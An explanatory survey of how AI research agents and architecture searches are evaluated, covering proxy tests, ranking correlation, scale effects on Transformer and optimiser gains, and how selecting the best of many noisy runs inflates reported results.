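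The result for English shows that architecture can matter more than settings, but much of the gain did not require an agent. Random architectures achieved about three quarters of the free agent's improvement without tuning. The agent probably has some advantage, since four of its five runs beat every random run. To measure that advantage fairly, the random architectures would need tuning too.

The 81% share also depends on the starting point. Wijaya deliberately began with an architecture that nobody had optimised for these data, which left room to improve it. Starting from a better architecture or worse settings would lower the share.

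Wijaya also tested whether the agent's changes carry over to other data, and reports that all 41 did, with less than 1% loss in performance. This criterion is loose because the whole improvement was only 2.6% for English, 1.7% for SMILES and 0.25% for proteins. A change could cancel the entire gain on proteins and still pass. The most widely useful changes included two techniques that were already well known: gated layers and grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting parts of the attention mechanism share data.

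### What a 94% share of variance means

In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) argues that agents mainly search over architectures. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Each experiment combined a backbone, a fixed, pretrained network that turns video frames into numbers, with a smaller trainable encoder that tracks changes over time. The agents chose from six backbones and five encoders, and they also set the loss and the training settings.

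Li grouped the experiments by backbone and encoder and calculated how much of the variance in scores lay between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the score of one experiment, *ȳ<sub>g</sub>* is the average of a group with *n<sub>g</sub>* experiments, and *ȳ* is the overall average. The result was 94%, based on 838 experiments in 12 groups, all run after Li had fixed several bugs. Li takes this as evidence that the agents did more than tune settings.

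This share depends heavily on which architectures are in the sample and how often each appears. When Li took ten experiments from each of 11 groups, the share fell to 50%. Among experiments with the best backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance. Most of the 94% therefore reflects how much better a backbone built for video works on this task than backbones built for still images. Removing the weak backbones from the options would lower the share, and adding a useless one would raise it, even if the agents behaved the same way.

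Architecture also explained most of the variance (75%) in a second dataset, where a different backbone performed best. But those 31 experiments used randomly chosen configurations, so architecture can explain a high share of the variance without any agent. The share reflects the available options rather than how agents search them.

The comparison with random search is more informative. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision (a measure of detection accuracy, where 1 is perfect) was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random configurations. However, Li started counting the agents' experiments after the last bug fix, when they had already run more than 7,000, while random search had no earlier experiments to build on. The best random configurations also used V-JEPA 2.

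Choosing a good backbone from a list is useful and goes beyond tuning a number, but it is not inventing an architecture. The agents went beyond the list when they proposed combining three backbones, and the best version of that idea ranked tenth.

### Execution-grounded research

Si and colleagues gave language models much more freedom. The models proposed ideas in plain language, and an automated system turned each idea into code and ran it. An evolutionary search then put earlier ideas and their results into the prompts for the next round. The search had ten rounds, with 50 or 80 ideas in each.

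One task was to improve the post-training of a small model, which here meant training an existing model further on mathematics problems. The original code reached 48.0% accuracy using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model answers each question several times and learns from the answers that beat the group's average. The best idea, from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. Si and colleagues picked the best idea by its accuracy on the same problems used to report its score, so 69.4% is probably a little too high.

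The winning idea replaced the GRPO objective with a simpler one and carefully tuned the settings. Si and colleagues classify this as tuning because the code already offered the simpler objective as an option. AI4AI-Bench would count replacing the objective as a change to the algorithm. Either way, the agent chose a known method rather than inventing one.

| Language model | Share of ideas that were tuning | Best accuracy, tuning | Best accuracy, algorithmic |
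|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 41.1% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.7% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 50.2% | 60.0% |

Most of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's gain seems to have come from the simpler objective and a tuned learning rate. Its best algorithmic idea reached 67.4%, close to the 69.4% it reached by tuning, but many of its algorithmic ideas also included both of those changes. Three published examples that added a new mechanism to them scored 65.6%, 39.4% and 19.2%, all below 69.4%. The other two models gained 12 to 14 percentage points with new code and only about two by tuning, but only about 20 of each model's 500 ideas involved tuning.

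The second task was to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible, starting from code based on nanoGPT, a compact open-source training program. The best recipe, from Claude 4.5 Opus, cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. People competing on the same task had reached 2.1 minutes by December 2025.

That recipe combined gated layers, extra connections between layers and averaging of the weights over time with new values for the learning rate and several other settings. It lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.141 with training time fixed at 25 minutes. Si and colleagues did not test the parts separately, so the exact share of the gain that came from tuning is unknown. The same model's best idea labeled as tuning reached 3.147, while the single architectural changes they list each reached only 3.239 to 3.252. The gain therefore seems to come from many small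 changes together, and tuning was probably a large part of it. However, a language model assigned the labels, and a recipe this mixed is hard to classify.

Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. The reward for each idea was its experimental result, or zero if its code failed. On the mathematics task, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best result in each round did not improve. On the nanoGPT task, the model came to rely on two easy ideas, which were swapping one normalisation method for another and averaging the weights over time. These made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. Rewarding the average result favoured safe ideas, although in research one very good idea is usually worth more than many acceptable ones.

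### How far agents' designs are from human ones

In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured novelty directly. They collected 327 human entries for six tasks, including bird classification and weather forecasting, and described each method as a set of choices, one for each module. An agent's distance from human work is the number of modules in which its method differs from the most similar human one, so an agent that only tunes the settings of a human method has a distance of zero.

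Of the agents' methods, 45.3% had a distance of zero, and another 28.4% differed in one module. Only 3.2% did not fit the modules at all, and none of these scored in the top quarter for its task.

The agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 combinations of agent, task and access to reference papers. Eight of the ten were on one task, classifying emotions in text. In all ten, the best method combined the predictions of several models, a standard way to raise accuracy. Recombination can still produce a better model. In weather forecasting, the best agent method differed from every human method in at least three modules.

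These figures may understate novelty. If an agent made a new choice within an existing module, *When AI Designs AI* counts the method as part of the human design space. Such choices made up only 4.7% of the total, but one of them could still be important. The study also doesn't measure how far each human method was from the ones before it. Researchers reuse and recombine earlier methods too, so these distances alone don't show that agents are less original than people.

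## Why cheap, small tests can pick the wrong design

Whether an agent tunes settings or invents methods, it nearly always chooses which ideas to keep by running tests much smaller than the final model's training run. Autoresearch trains each candidate for five minutes. ASI-Arch, a system in which language models design new architectures, screens its candidates using models with 20 million weights. If these small tests rank candidates wrongly, the search can discard its best proposals.

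Searches use proxy evaluations because training every candidate in full takes too much compute. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) used evolution to look for a version of the Transformer that reaches the lowest perplexity in 24 hours on a TPU chip. Training all of its roughly 25,000 candidates for 24 hours would have taken 600,000 chip-hours. Instead, the search trained candidates for at most seven hours and dropped the worse half at several points, so the average candidate took 1.1 hours.

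So and colleagues chose seven hours because an ordinary Transformer comes within 90% of its 24-hour perplexity by then. But a short test is useful only if it ranks the candidates correctly, however close its scores are to the final ones. If every score is off by the same 10%, the ranking doesn't change, but errors of up to 1% can change the ranking of designs that differ by only half a percent. So and colleagues also retrained the best 100 candidates before choosing a winner, which corrects mistakes among those 100 but can't bring back a good design that the program dropped earlier.

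### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. For *n* designs, take every possible pair and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (*s*) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (*r*). If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{s-r}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and near 0 for unrelated rankings. The chance that a randomly chosen pair is in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2.

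Suppose that full training ranks four designs A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a proxy ranks them B, C, A, D. There are six pairs. The proxy reverses A–B and A–C and keeps the other four, so

$$\tau = \frac{4-2}{6} = 0.33.$$

A proxy that ranks them A, D, B, C also reverses two pairs and has the same tau, but it ranks the best design first. Tau measures agreement over the whole list, while a search depends mostly on whether the top of the list is right.

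### Shared weights and shallower networks

Weight sharing reduced the computation NAS needs, but Yu and colleagues found that it ranked designs poorly. They trained shared weights on randomly chosen designs, much as Li and Talwalkar had, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from training each design separately. They repeated the experiment ten times.

Another common shortcut is to search with a shallower network than the final one. DARTS searches with a network of 8 cells but builds its final network from 20, on the assumption that the best cell in a shallow network is also the best in a deep one. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained 32 random designs at two depths. As a control, they trained 32 designs twice at the same depth with different random seeds.

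| Difference between the two rankings | Kendall's tau | Chance that a pair keeps its order |
|---|---|---|
| Shared or separate weights, recurrent cells for text | −0.004 | 50% |
| Shared or separate weights, convolutional cells for images | 0.195 | 60% |
| Number of cells in the network | 0.54 | 77% |
| Random seed only | 0.48 | 74% |

For recurrent cells, ranking designs by their performance with shared weights was on average no better than ranking them at random. Tau, the correlation between this ranking and the true one, ranged from −0.116 to 0.282 over the ten runs, and in a typical run the top-ranked design was actually the sixth best of 32. For convolutional cells, tau fell from 0.441 in the smallest search space to 0.195 in the largest, so the rankings became less accurate as more designs shared the same weights.

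These results don't show that every form of weight sharing fails. Yu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 that trained the shared weights differently and found a strong correlation, although it compared only a small sample of designs. TuNAS also used shared weights and clearly beat random search. Even a rough ranking can be useful in spaces where designs differ more.

The evidence for a depth gap is weaker than it looks. Changing the number of cells moved some designs by as many as 18 places out of 32, and Yang and colleagues call the effect real, but changing only the seed disturbed the ranking slightly more. Random DARTS designs are so similar that chance variation in a single training run can reorder them. The experiment shows that a single run at eight cells poorly predicts a single run at 20, but it doesn't show that depth is the reason.

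Stopping training early also makes the ranking of designs less reliable. Among Yang and colleagues' 214 random designs, the correlation between accuracy partway through training and final accuracy rose slowly and almost steadily with the number of epochs. Averaging accuracy over neighbouring epochs made the early scores better predictors of final accuracy without any extra training.

### Retests of Transformer improvements

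A proxy for a language model usually differs from the full model in size, data and code at once. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues held size roughly constant and tested whether published improvements still worked in another team's code. They rebuilt dozens of Transformer variants at about 223 million weights, matched each to the original Transformer by number of weights or amount of computation where they could, and trained them all with nearly the same settings. Most variants did not help much. Those that did usually made a small change, such as using a different activation function, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues used.

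One variant was the Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary search had produced by starting from the original design.

| Measure | Original Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Final training loss on held-out text (lower is better) | 1.838 | 1.863 |
| Language understanding, SuperGLUE | 71.66 | 73.67 |
| Summarisation, XSum | 17.78 | 10.76 |
| Question answering, WebQuestions | 23.02 | 24.07 |
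| English–German translation | 26.62 | 26.58 |

The searched design did better on two tasks, much worse on summarisation and about the same on translation. Its perplexity was about 2.5% higher, but it used about a tenth less computation per step. On this evidence, it was a different trade-off rather than a general improvement.

New designs may need their own settings to perform well. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, but only two improved on their first attempt, and the best still fell short of the original Transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. But they tuned only the Universal Transformer, so some of the other variants might have done better with tuning.

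In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer modifications at 1.2 billion weights and scored each by its average accuracy on 12 tasks. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, two modifications were significantly better than the baseline and five were significantly worse. But when they trained one of the two better modifications, HybridNorm, at 3 billion weights, training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three random seeds.

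The results at the two sizes agreed on whether a modification helped. Seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion weights completed training at 3 billion, and all seven scored above it again, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Their order changed, and the best at the smaller size came sixth at the larger one. But with seven modifications and mostly one run of each, the change in order could easily be noise. A test at 1.2 billion weights seems good enough to reject harmful changes, but not to pick the best of several similar ones.

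Zhao and colleagues also found that validation loss, the usual score, can be misleading. A variant called Sigmoid Attention had a validation loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy on the tasks was 16 percentage points lower. An agent that selects on loss alone would have rated the variant almost as good as the baseline.

### Primer and the size of its gain

Primer is the best-known case of a small architecture search that seems to have found a lasting improvement. The search edited the basic operations in the Transformer's program, using models of about 35 million weights. Most of the gain came from two simple changes: squaring the activation function's output and adding a small convolution inside the attention mechanism.

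On the search task, Primer reached the ordinary Transformer's final quality at least 1.7 times faster. Next, So and colleagues trained a version of Primer with 537 million weights in the setup of T5, an established Google model. They also built a stronger baseline by adding known improvements to T5. The table gives the TPU-hours each model needed to reach two levels of perplexity.

| Target perplexity | Original T5 | Strengthened baseline | Primer |
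|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | Not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

The paper's headline gain of 4.2 times is relative to the original T5, and most of it comes from known improvements. The strengthened baseline was about 3.4 times as efficient as the original, and Primer was only about 1.2 times as efficient as that baseline at the same perplexity. At the lower perplexity, Primer's advantage over the strengthened baseline grew to 2.0 times.

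So and colleagues claim that the savings grow with compute, which can mean two things. When they chose the best model size for each budget, loss followed a power law,

$$l = a\,c^{-k},$$

where *c* is training compute. Primer and the Transformer had roughly the same exponent *k*, so Primer needed a constant fraction 1/*b* of the compute at every level of loss. The saving is

$$c - \frac{c}{b} = c\left(1-\frac{1}{b}\right).$$

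The amount of compute saved therefore grows with the budget, but the compute-equivalent gain stays at *b*. The gain grows only when the model size is fixed and training continues, because the baseline's improvement then slows down and matching even a slightly better model takes much more compute. As So and colleagues acknowledge, a researcher could exploit this by training the baseline for longer than necessary.

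At 1.9 billion weights, Primer matched a Transformer while using a third of the compute, but that comparison left out the strengthened baseline. Zhao and colleagues later tested the squared activation alone against a modern baseline. It raised average accuracy by 0.5 percentage points at 1.2 billion weights, which was not statistically significant after correction, and by 0.9 points in a single run at 3 billion. These results suggest a modest gain that persists in models more than 80 times larger than those in the search.

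The same search also made one layer in each block 12 times as wide as the layers around it. This change greatly improved results in models with 35 million weights but helped less in larger ones, which is why So and colleagues left it out of the version they recommended.

### Do faster optimisers stay faster?

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW has long been the standard one for language models, and many papers have claimed that other optimisers train them 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) retested ten rivals, tuning every optimiser with equal care. Tuning just one setting, the learning rate, in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a model with 100 million weights train up to twice as fast. A rival could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW just because nobody had tuned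 the AdamW baseline.

To calculate a speed-up, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as the amount of training data *D* increased,

$$\hat{L}(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta,$$

and worked out how much data AdamW would need to match the rival's loss. The ratio of the two amounts of data is the speed-up. The fastest rivals, including Muon and SOAP, multiply the updates by whole matrices instead of scaling each weight's update separately. Their advantage fell from as much as 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon no longer improved average accuracy on other tasks. Curves fitted to 16 runs predicted that it would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

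Comparing optimisers partway through training could also pick the wrong one, because their loss curves sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell towards the end. The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Muon led when models trained on a standard amount of data for their size, but SOAP overtook it at eight or more times that amount.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation for the shrinking advantage. The best learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) change as a model grows, and the right rule for changing them depends on the optimiser. With suitable rules, Muon, SOAP and a third optimiser, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When the researchers kept the settings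 constant, the advantage quickly disappeared. With a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's efficiency fell to less than 1.1 times AdamW's at the largest size.

Small tuning errors matter so much because loss improves very slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to *C*<sup>−α</sup>, a small change in loss corresponds to a change in compute of

$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\frac{dL}{L}.$$

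For language models, α can be as low as 0.05, so a 2% error in the loss becomes a 40% error in the estimated compute, which is as large as the advantage in dispute.

Qiu and colleagues have the better evidence about tuning at large sizes. They halved and doubled the learning rate and weight decay of all four optimisers in the larger models and found no improvement. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for a model with 1.2 billion weights from smaller models, and fully checked them only for AdamW. The two results do not directly conflict, because Qiu and colleagues used much smaller batches and, in their main comparison, only the standard amount of data. When a gain shrinks as models get larger, the cause may be a limit of the method or a fault in the larger test.

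An automated search over programs produced Lion, one of the optimisers in these retests. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, Lion performed close to AdamW but fell further behind as models grew. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that Lion and similar methods could beat AdamW with large batches, but this advantage did not last in larger models.

### How much progress depends on scale

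The opposite pattern, a gain that grows with compute, may account for most of the past progress in language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations one at a time on small models. Together, the innovations gave a gain of only 7.9 times, less than the 21.7 times that multiplying their separate gains would have given.

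They then trained models of several sizes to see how the gains changed with scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, grew from 7.9 times at an easy target loss to 29 times at a harder one. Extending the fitted curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. Another innovation, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, adds 3.7 times at that scale. Everything else adds about 2.6 times, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the share of the two scale-dependent innovations is

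$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3360} = 88\%.$$

The exact percentage is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than 29 million weights. Their curves start at about 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations, and the 2023 figure is a million times higher. Better tuning of the LSTM could also reduce the gap. But the scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the total when they varied the difference between the two curves' exponents by 25% in either direction. Most other changes they tested gave similar gains at every size they tried, so scale dependence seems to come from a few large innovations.

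### Two kinds of mistake

A small test can promote a design whose advantage fades, such as Primer's very wide layer. It can also reject a design that would pay off only at a larger size. A simple made-up case shows how both mistakes can happen at once. Let *C* be training compute, measured in multiples of the proxy's compute, and suppose that two designs have losses

$$L_A = C^{-0.05}, \qquad L_B = 1.02\,C^{-0.055}.$$

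In the proxy test, where *C* = 1, design B is 2% worse and the search discards it. The curves cross at

$$C = 1.02^{1/0.005} \approx 52.$$

Beyond 52 times the proxy's compute, B is better. At 10,000 times, A would need about 1.7 times as much compute to match it.

When a small test promotes a bad design, someone eventually trains it at full size and discovers the mistake. Nobody trains the rejected designs at full size, so a search can keep missing the best ideas without anyone noticing. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. Nobody knows how common such algorithms are, because they would usually be rejected after small tests.

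Rankings can also reverse over a much smaller range of model sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares different numbers of training repetitions on a limited set of Wikipedia text. Repeating the text 36 times gave a lower loss than 24 times for a model with 35 million weights, but 24 was clearly better for one with 80 million.

### Testing at several sizes

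The usual remedy is to train each serious candidate and a well-tuned baseline at several sizes, fit a curve to each, and compare the curves at the size that matters. This costs far more than a single small test. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data, and developers usually increase the two together, so a model ten times as large takes about 100 times the compute. For the four sizes that Wen and colleagues used, the cost relative to the smallest is

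$$1 + \left(\frac{300}{130}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{520}{130}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1200}{130}\right)^2 \approx 108.$$

The compute needed to test one design at all four sizes could screen 108 designs at the smallest size, and the largest run uses nearly 80% of it. Tuning each size separately would multiply the compute further, which is why rules like those of Qiu and colleagues are valuable.

Training every model on the same amount of data takes less compute. Zhao and colleagues estimate that repeating their whole comparison at 3 billion weights would take about 2.5 times the compute of the one at 1.2 billion. They had enough to attempt only 13 of the 20 configurations at the larger size, including the baseline. A search that produces thousands of candidates has to screen most of them at a small size and save the larger tests for a few finalists, so it can more easily catch designs whose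 advantage shrinks with size than designs that pull ahead only at larger sizes. Advancing some candidates that are slightly behind but improve quickly with size would reduce that bias.

Changing how the small models are trained can also make small tests more reliable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes more than 20,000 training runs that compared ways of selecting training data. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small-model and large-model results was below 0.75. With very low learning rates in the small models, it rose above 0.92. This change requires almost no extra compute, but the experiments compared data, and it may not work for comparing architectures.

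Fitted curves can be wrong as well. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI fitted such curves to decide how to divide compute between model size and data. Their rule recommended too little data for large models, partly because their experiments were too small. Within the range they had tested, the rule worked about as well as the one that replaced it two years later, so they could see little sign of the error in their own runs. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes the general point that small runs alone cannot establish that their results hold at a larger scale. A claim about large models needs at least one run well beyond the sizes used to fit the curve, with the prediction written down beforehand.

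## How picking the best of many noisy runs inflates results

Full-size tests are noisy too, because training depends on chance. A number called the random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, and changing only the seed changes the final score. A search that keeps its highest scorer therefore tends to choose a candidate that was lucky as well as good, so the winning score overstates the candidate's quality. This is called the selection effect, or the winner's curse.

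### The best of many equal candidates

Let the observed score of candidate *i* be

$$X_i = q_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is its true quality (its average score over many seeds and fresh data) and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose first that all *n* candidates have the same quality μ and that the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The best score then averages μ + *m<sub>n</sub>*σ, where *m<sub>n</sub>* is the expected largest of *n* draws *Z<sub>i</sub>* from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

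There is a simple upper limit on *m<sub>n</sub>*. For any positive number *t*,

$$\exp(t\,m_n) \le E\left[\exp(t \max_i Z_i)\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} E\left[\exp(t Z_i)\right] = n \exp(t^2/2).$$

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives

$$m_n \le \frac{\ln n}{t} + \frac{t}{2}.$$

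The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2 ln *n*), where it also equals √(2 ln *n*). This bound is nearly exact for very large *n* but somewhat too high for realistic searches.

| Equal candidates | √(2 ln *n*) | Expected best, in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.77 |
| 214 | 3.28 | 2.77 |
| 1,773 | 3.87 | 3.40 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of runs. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments, about eight times the 214 designs that Yang and colleagues trained, but this adds only about 0.6 standard deviations to the inflation.

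Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the best run should have reached about

$$90.02 + 3.85 \times 0.23 = 90.91.$$

The best seed reached 90.83%, which was 1.82 points above the worst, although every run used the same architecture and training recipe. A search over 10,000 useless changes to this network could have reported a gain of 0.8 points.

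A lucky seed usually does not give a better network. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan trained another CIFAR-10 network with 60,000 seeds and split the test images into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Given the spread of the scores, their lead on the first half must have been roughly 0.27 points, so more than nine tenths of it disappeared. Most of the variation came from the limited number of test images. Among very short training runs, however, those that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

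### How much to discount the winner

In most searches, the candidates do differ in quality. Suppose that true quality varies around a mean μ with standard deviation *s*. The share of the observed variance that is real is then

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2},$$

and if both quality and noise are normally distributed, the expected quality of a candidate with observed score *X* is

$$E[q \mid X] = \mu + r\,(X - \mu).$$

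The slope is *r* because it equals the covariance of quality and score, *s*<sup>2</sup>, divided by the variance of the scores. It ranges from 0, when all the variation is noise and the best prediction is the average, to 1, when there is no noise and the score needs no correction.

The formula also applies to the winner. When μ and *r* are known and each candidate's noise is independent, the other candidates' scores provide no further information about the winner's quality.

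Yang and colleagues' experiments contain enough data for a worked example. They trained 32 random DARTS designs twice with different seeds, and accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average. The difference between two trainings of the same design has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and the average absolute size of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Therefore

$$0.13 = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma, \qquad \sigma = 0.115.$$

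The observed accuracies of the 214 designs had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so

$$r = 1 - \frac{0.115^2}{0.23^2} = 0.75.$$

The rankings give a second estimate. The two trainings agreed with a Kendall's tau of 0.48. For normal variables, this corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

$$\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2} \times 0.48\right) = 0.68.$$

That correlation is also an estimate of *r*, since the two scores of a design have only its true quality in common.

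The best of the 214 designs scored 97.56%, compared with an average of 97.03%. Its expected accuracy in a retest is

$$97.03 + 0.75 \times (97.56 - 97.03) = 97.43,$$

or 97.39% with the lower value of *r*. So the design would probably retest at about 97.4%. It would still beat the average design, but about a quarter to a third of its lead was probably luck.

The accuracies only roughly follow the assumed normal distribution. The best design is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, less than the expected 2.8, while the worst is 3.7 below it. The DARTS space seems to contain a few bad designs and no outstanding ones, so the best design may retest slightly below 97.4%. The two trainings also used the same test images. A design that happens to suit those images would score well both times, which makes *r* too high for predicting accuracy on new images.

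### Why more search raises both quality and exaggeration

On average, the winner's observed lead over the average candidate is *m<sub>n</sub>*√(*s*<sup>2</sup> + σ<sup>2</sup>). Its true lead is a fraction *r* of that, and the rest is exaggeration. The table uses *r* = 0.75 and the observed standard deviation of 0.23 points. In the 214-design experiment, the observed lead was 0.53 points, smaller than the formula gives, because the upper tail was missing.

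| Designs tried | Observed lead | True lead | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 214 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

A longer search finds a better design but also inflates its score more. If *r* were zero, a longer search would raise the score without improving the design.

The best way to divide a fixed number of training runs also depends on *r*. With 214 runs and *r* = 0.75, training 214 designs once and training 107 designs twice give winners of almost equal expected quality. With *r* = 0.2, noise dominates, and training 53 designs four times each would give the winner a true lead about 30% larger than training 214 designs once. Evaluation cascades are a compromise because they retest only the leaders.

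### Loops that keep every apparent improvement

Greedy agents keep any edit that improves the measured score, so they keep some harmful ones. A change that makes a model worse by one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison will still appear to be an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, the measured effect overstates the true effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average, as Hu and Tang (2026) calculate in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half a standard deviation.

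Hu and Tang measured the overstatement in loops where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current one. The researchers also tested the resulting instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-4B started from instructions that were already good. It classified questions (TREC) and customers' banking queries (Banking77). Each gain is an average over four runs.

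| Task | Questions used for selection | Gain reported by the loop | Gain on unused questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

With 16 questions, the loops reported large gains but made no real progress. Over eight runs, the overstatement averaged 16.3 points on TREC and 11.5 on Banking77, versus about 1.5 on each with 256 questions.

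But an inflated score does not always mean a bad choice. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that evolves instructions. With the same limit on evaluations, GEPA tried 91 versions when it used 16 validation questions and only 9 when it used 256. The real gain on TREC was about 19 points either way, but with 16 questions GEPA's validation score overstated it by 26.5 points. Trying more versions seems to have made up for the noisier selection.

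Loops that change training code have the same problem. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 693 runs of unchanged training code, that about one useless change in seven would look like an improvement when tested with a single seed. At that rate, if an agent proposed 100 useless changes, about 14 would look like improvements.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents with a rule against this. The system estimates σ from repeated runs of the same code. It accepts an improvement larger than 2σ immediately and reruns a smaller one with a second seed. The rule helps, but 2σ is a lenient threshold because both scores are noisy. If the current version's score comes from one ordinary run, a change with no real effect will appear to improve the score by more than 2σ about 8% of the time.

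### Seed noise in language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Repeating it is expensive, so researchers often compare designs using one run of each. Several groups have measured how much such runs vary.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across runs when both the starting weights and the data order changed. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Fixing one source of randomness therefore left most of the noise in place, though each figure comes from just five runs.

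Very short runs can be much noisier. *Who Moved the Frontier?* describes 26 five-minute runs of a version of autoresearch on a Mac mini. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.038 bits per byte, more than twice the total improvement of about 0.017 that Ferreira and colleagues' best method achieved on a GPU. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a Mac mini completes far less training in five minutes than a GPU. Some gains were still obvious, such as the one from halving the model's depth setting, which was about nine times the noise.

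Sometimes a few runs differ from the rest by more than a bell curve would predict. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Accuracy was mostly consistent, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and their losses had jumped suddenly during training. A search that trained each design once would probably reject a good design if its only run went this way.

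Larger models also vary between runs, especially on individual benchmarks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion weights differed greatly in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds, even when the data order stayed the same, though their perplexity was more stable.

Comparing two designs with the same seeds can cancel part of this noise. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), models with 3 billion weights first trained on artificial symbol sequences. With three seeds, ordinary models averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on a set of tasks. The artificial data added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the gain varied less than the scores. But on a grammar benchmark the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so someone who ran only one seed could have concluded either that the data helped or that it hurt.

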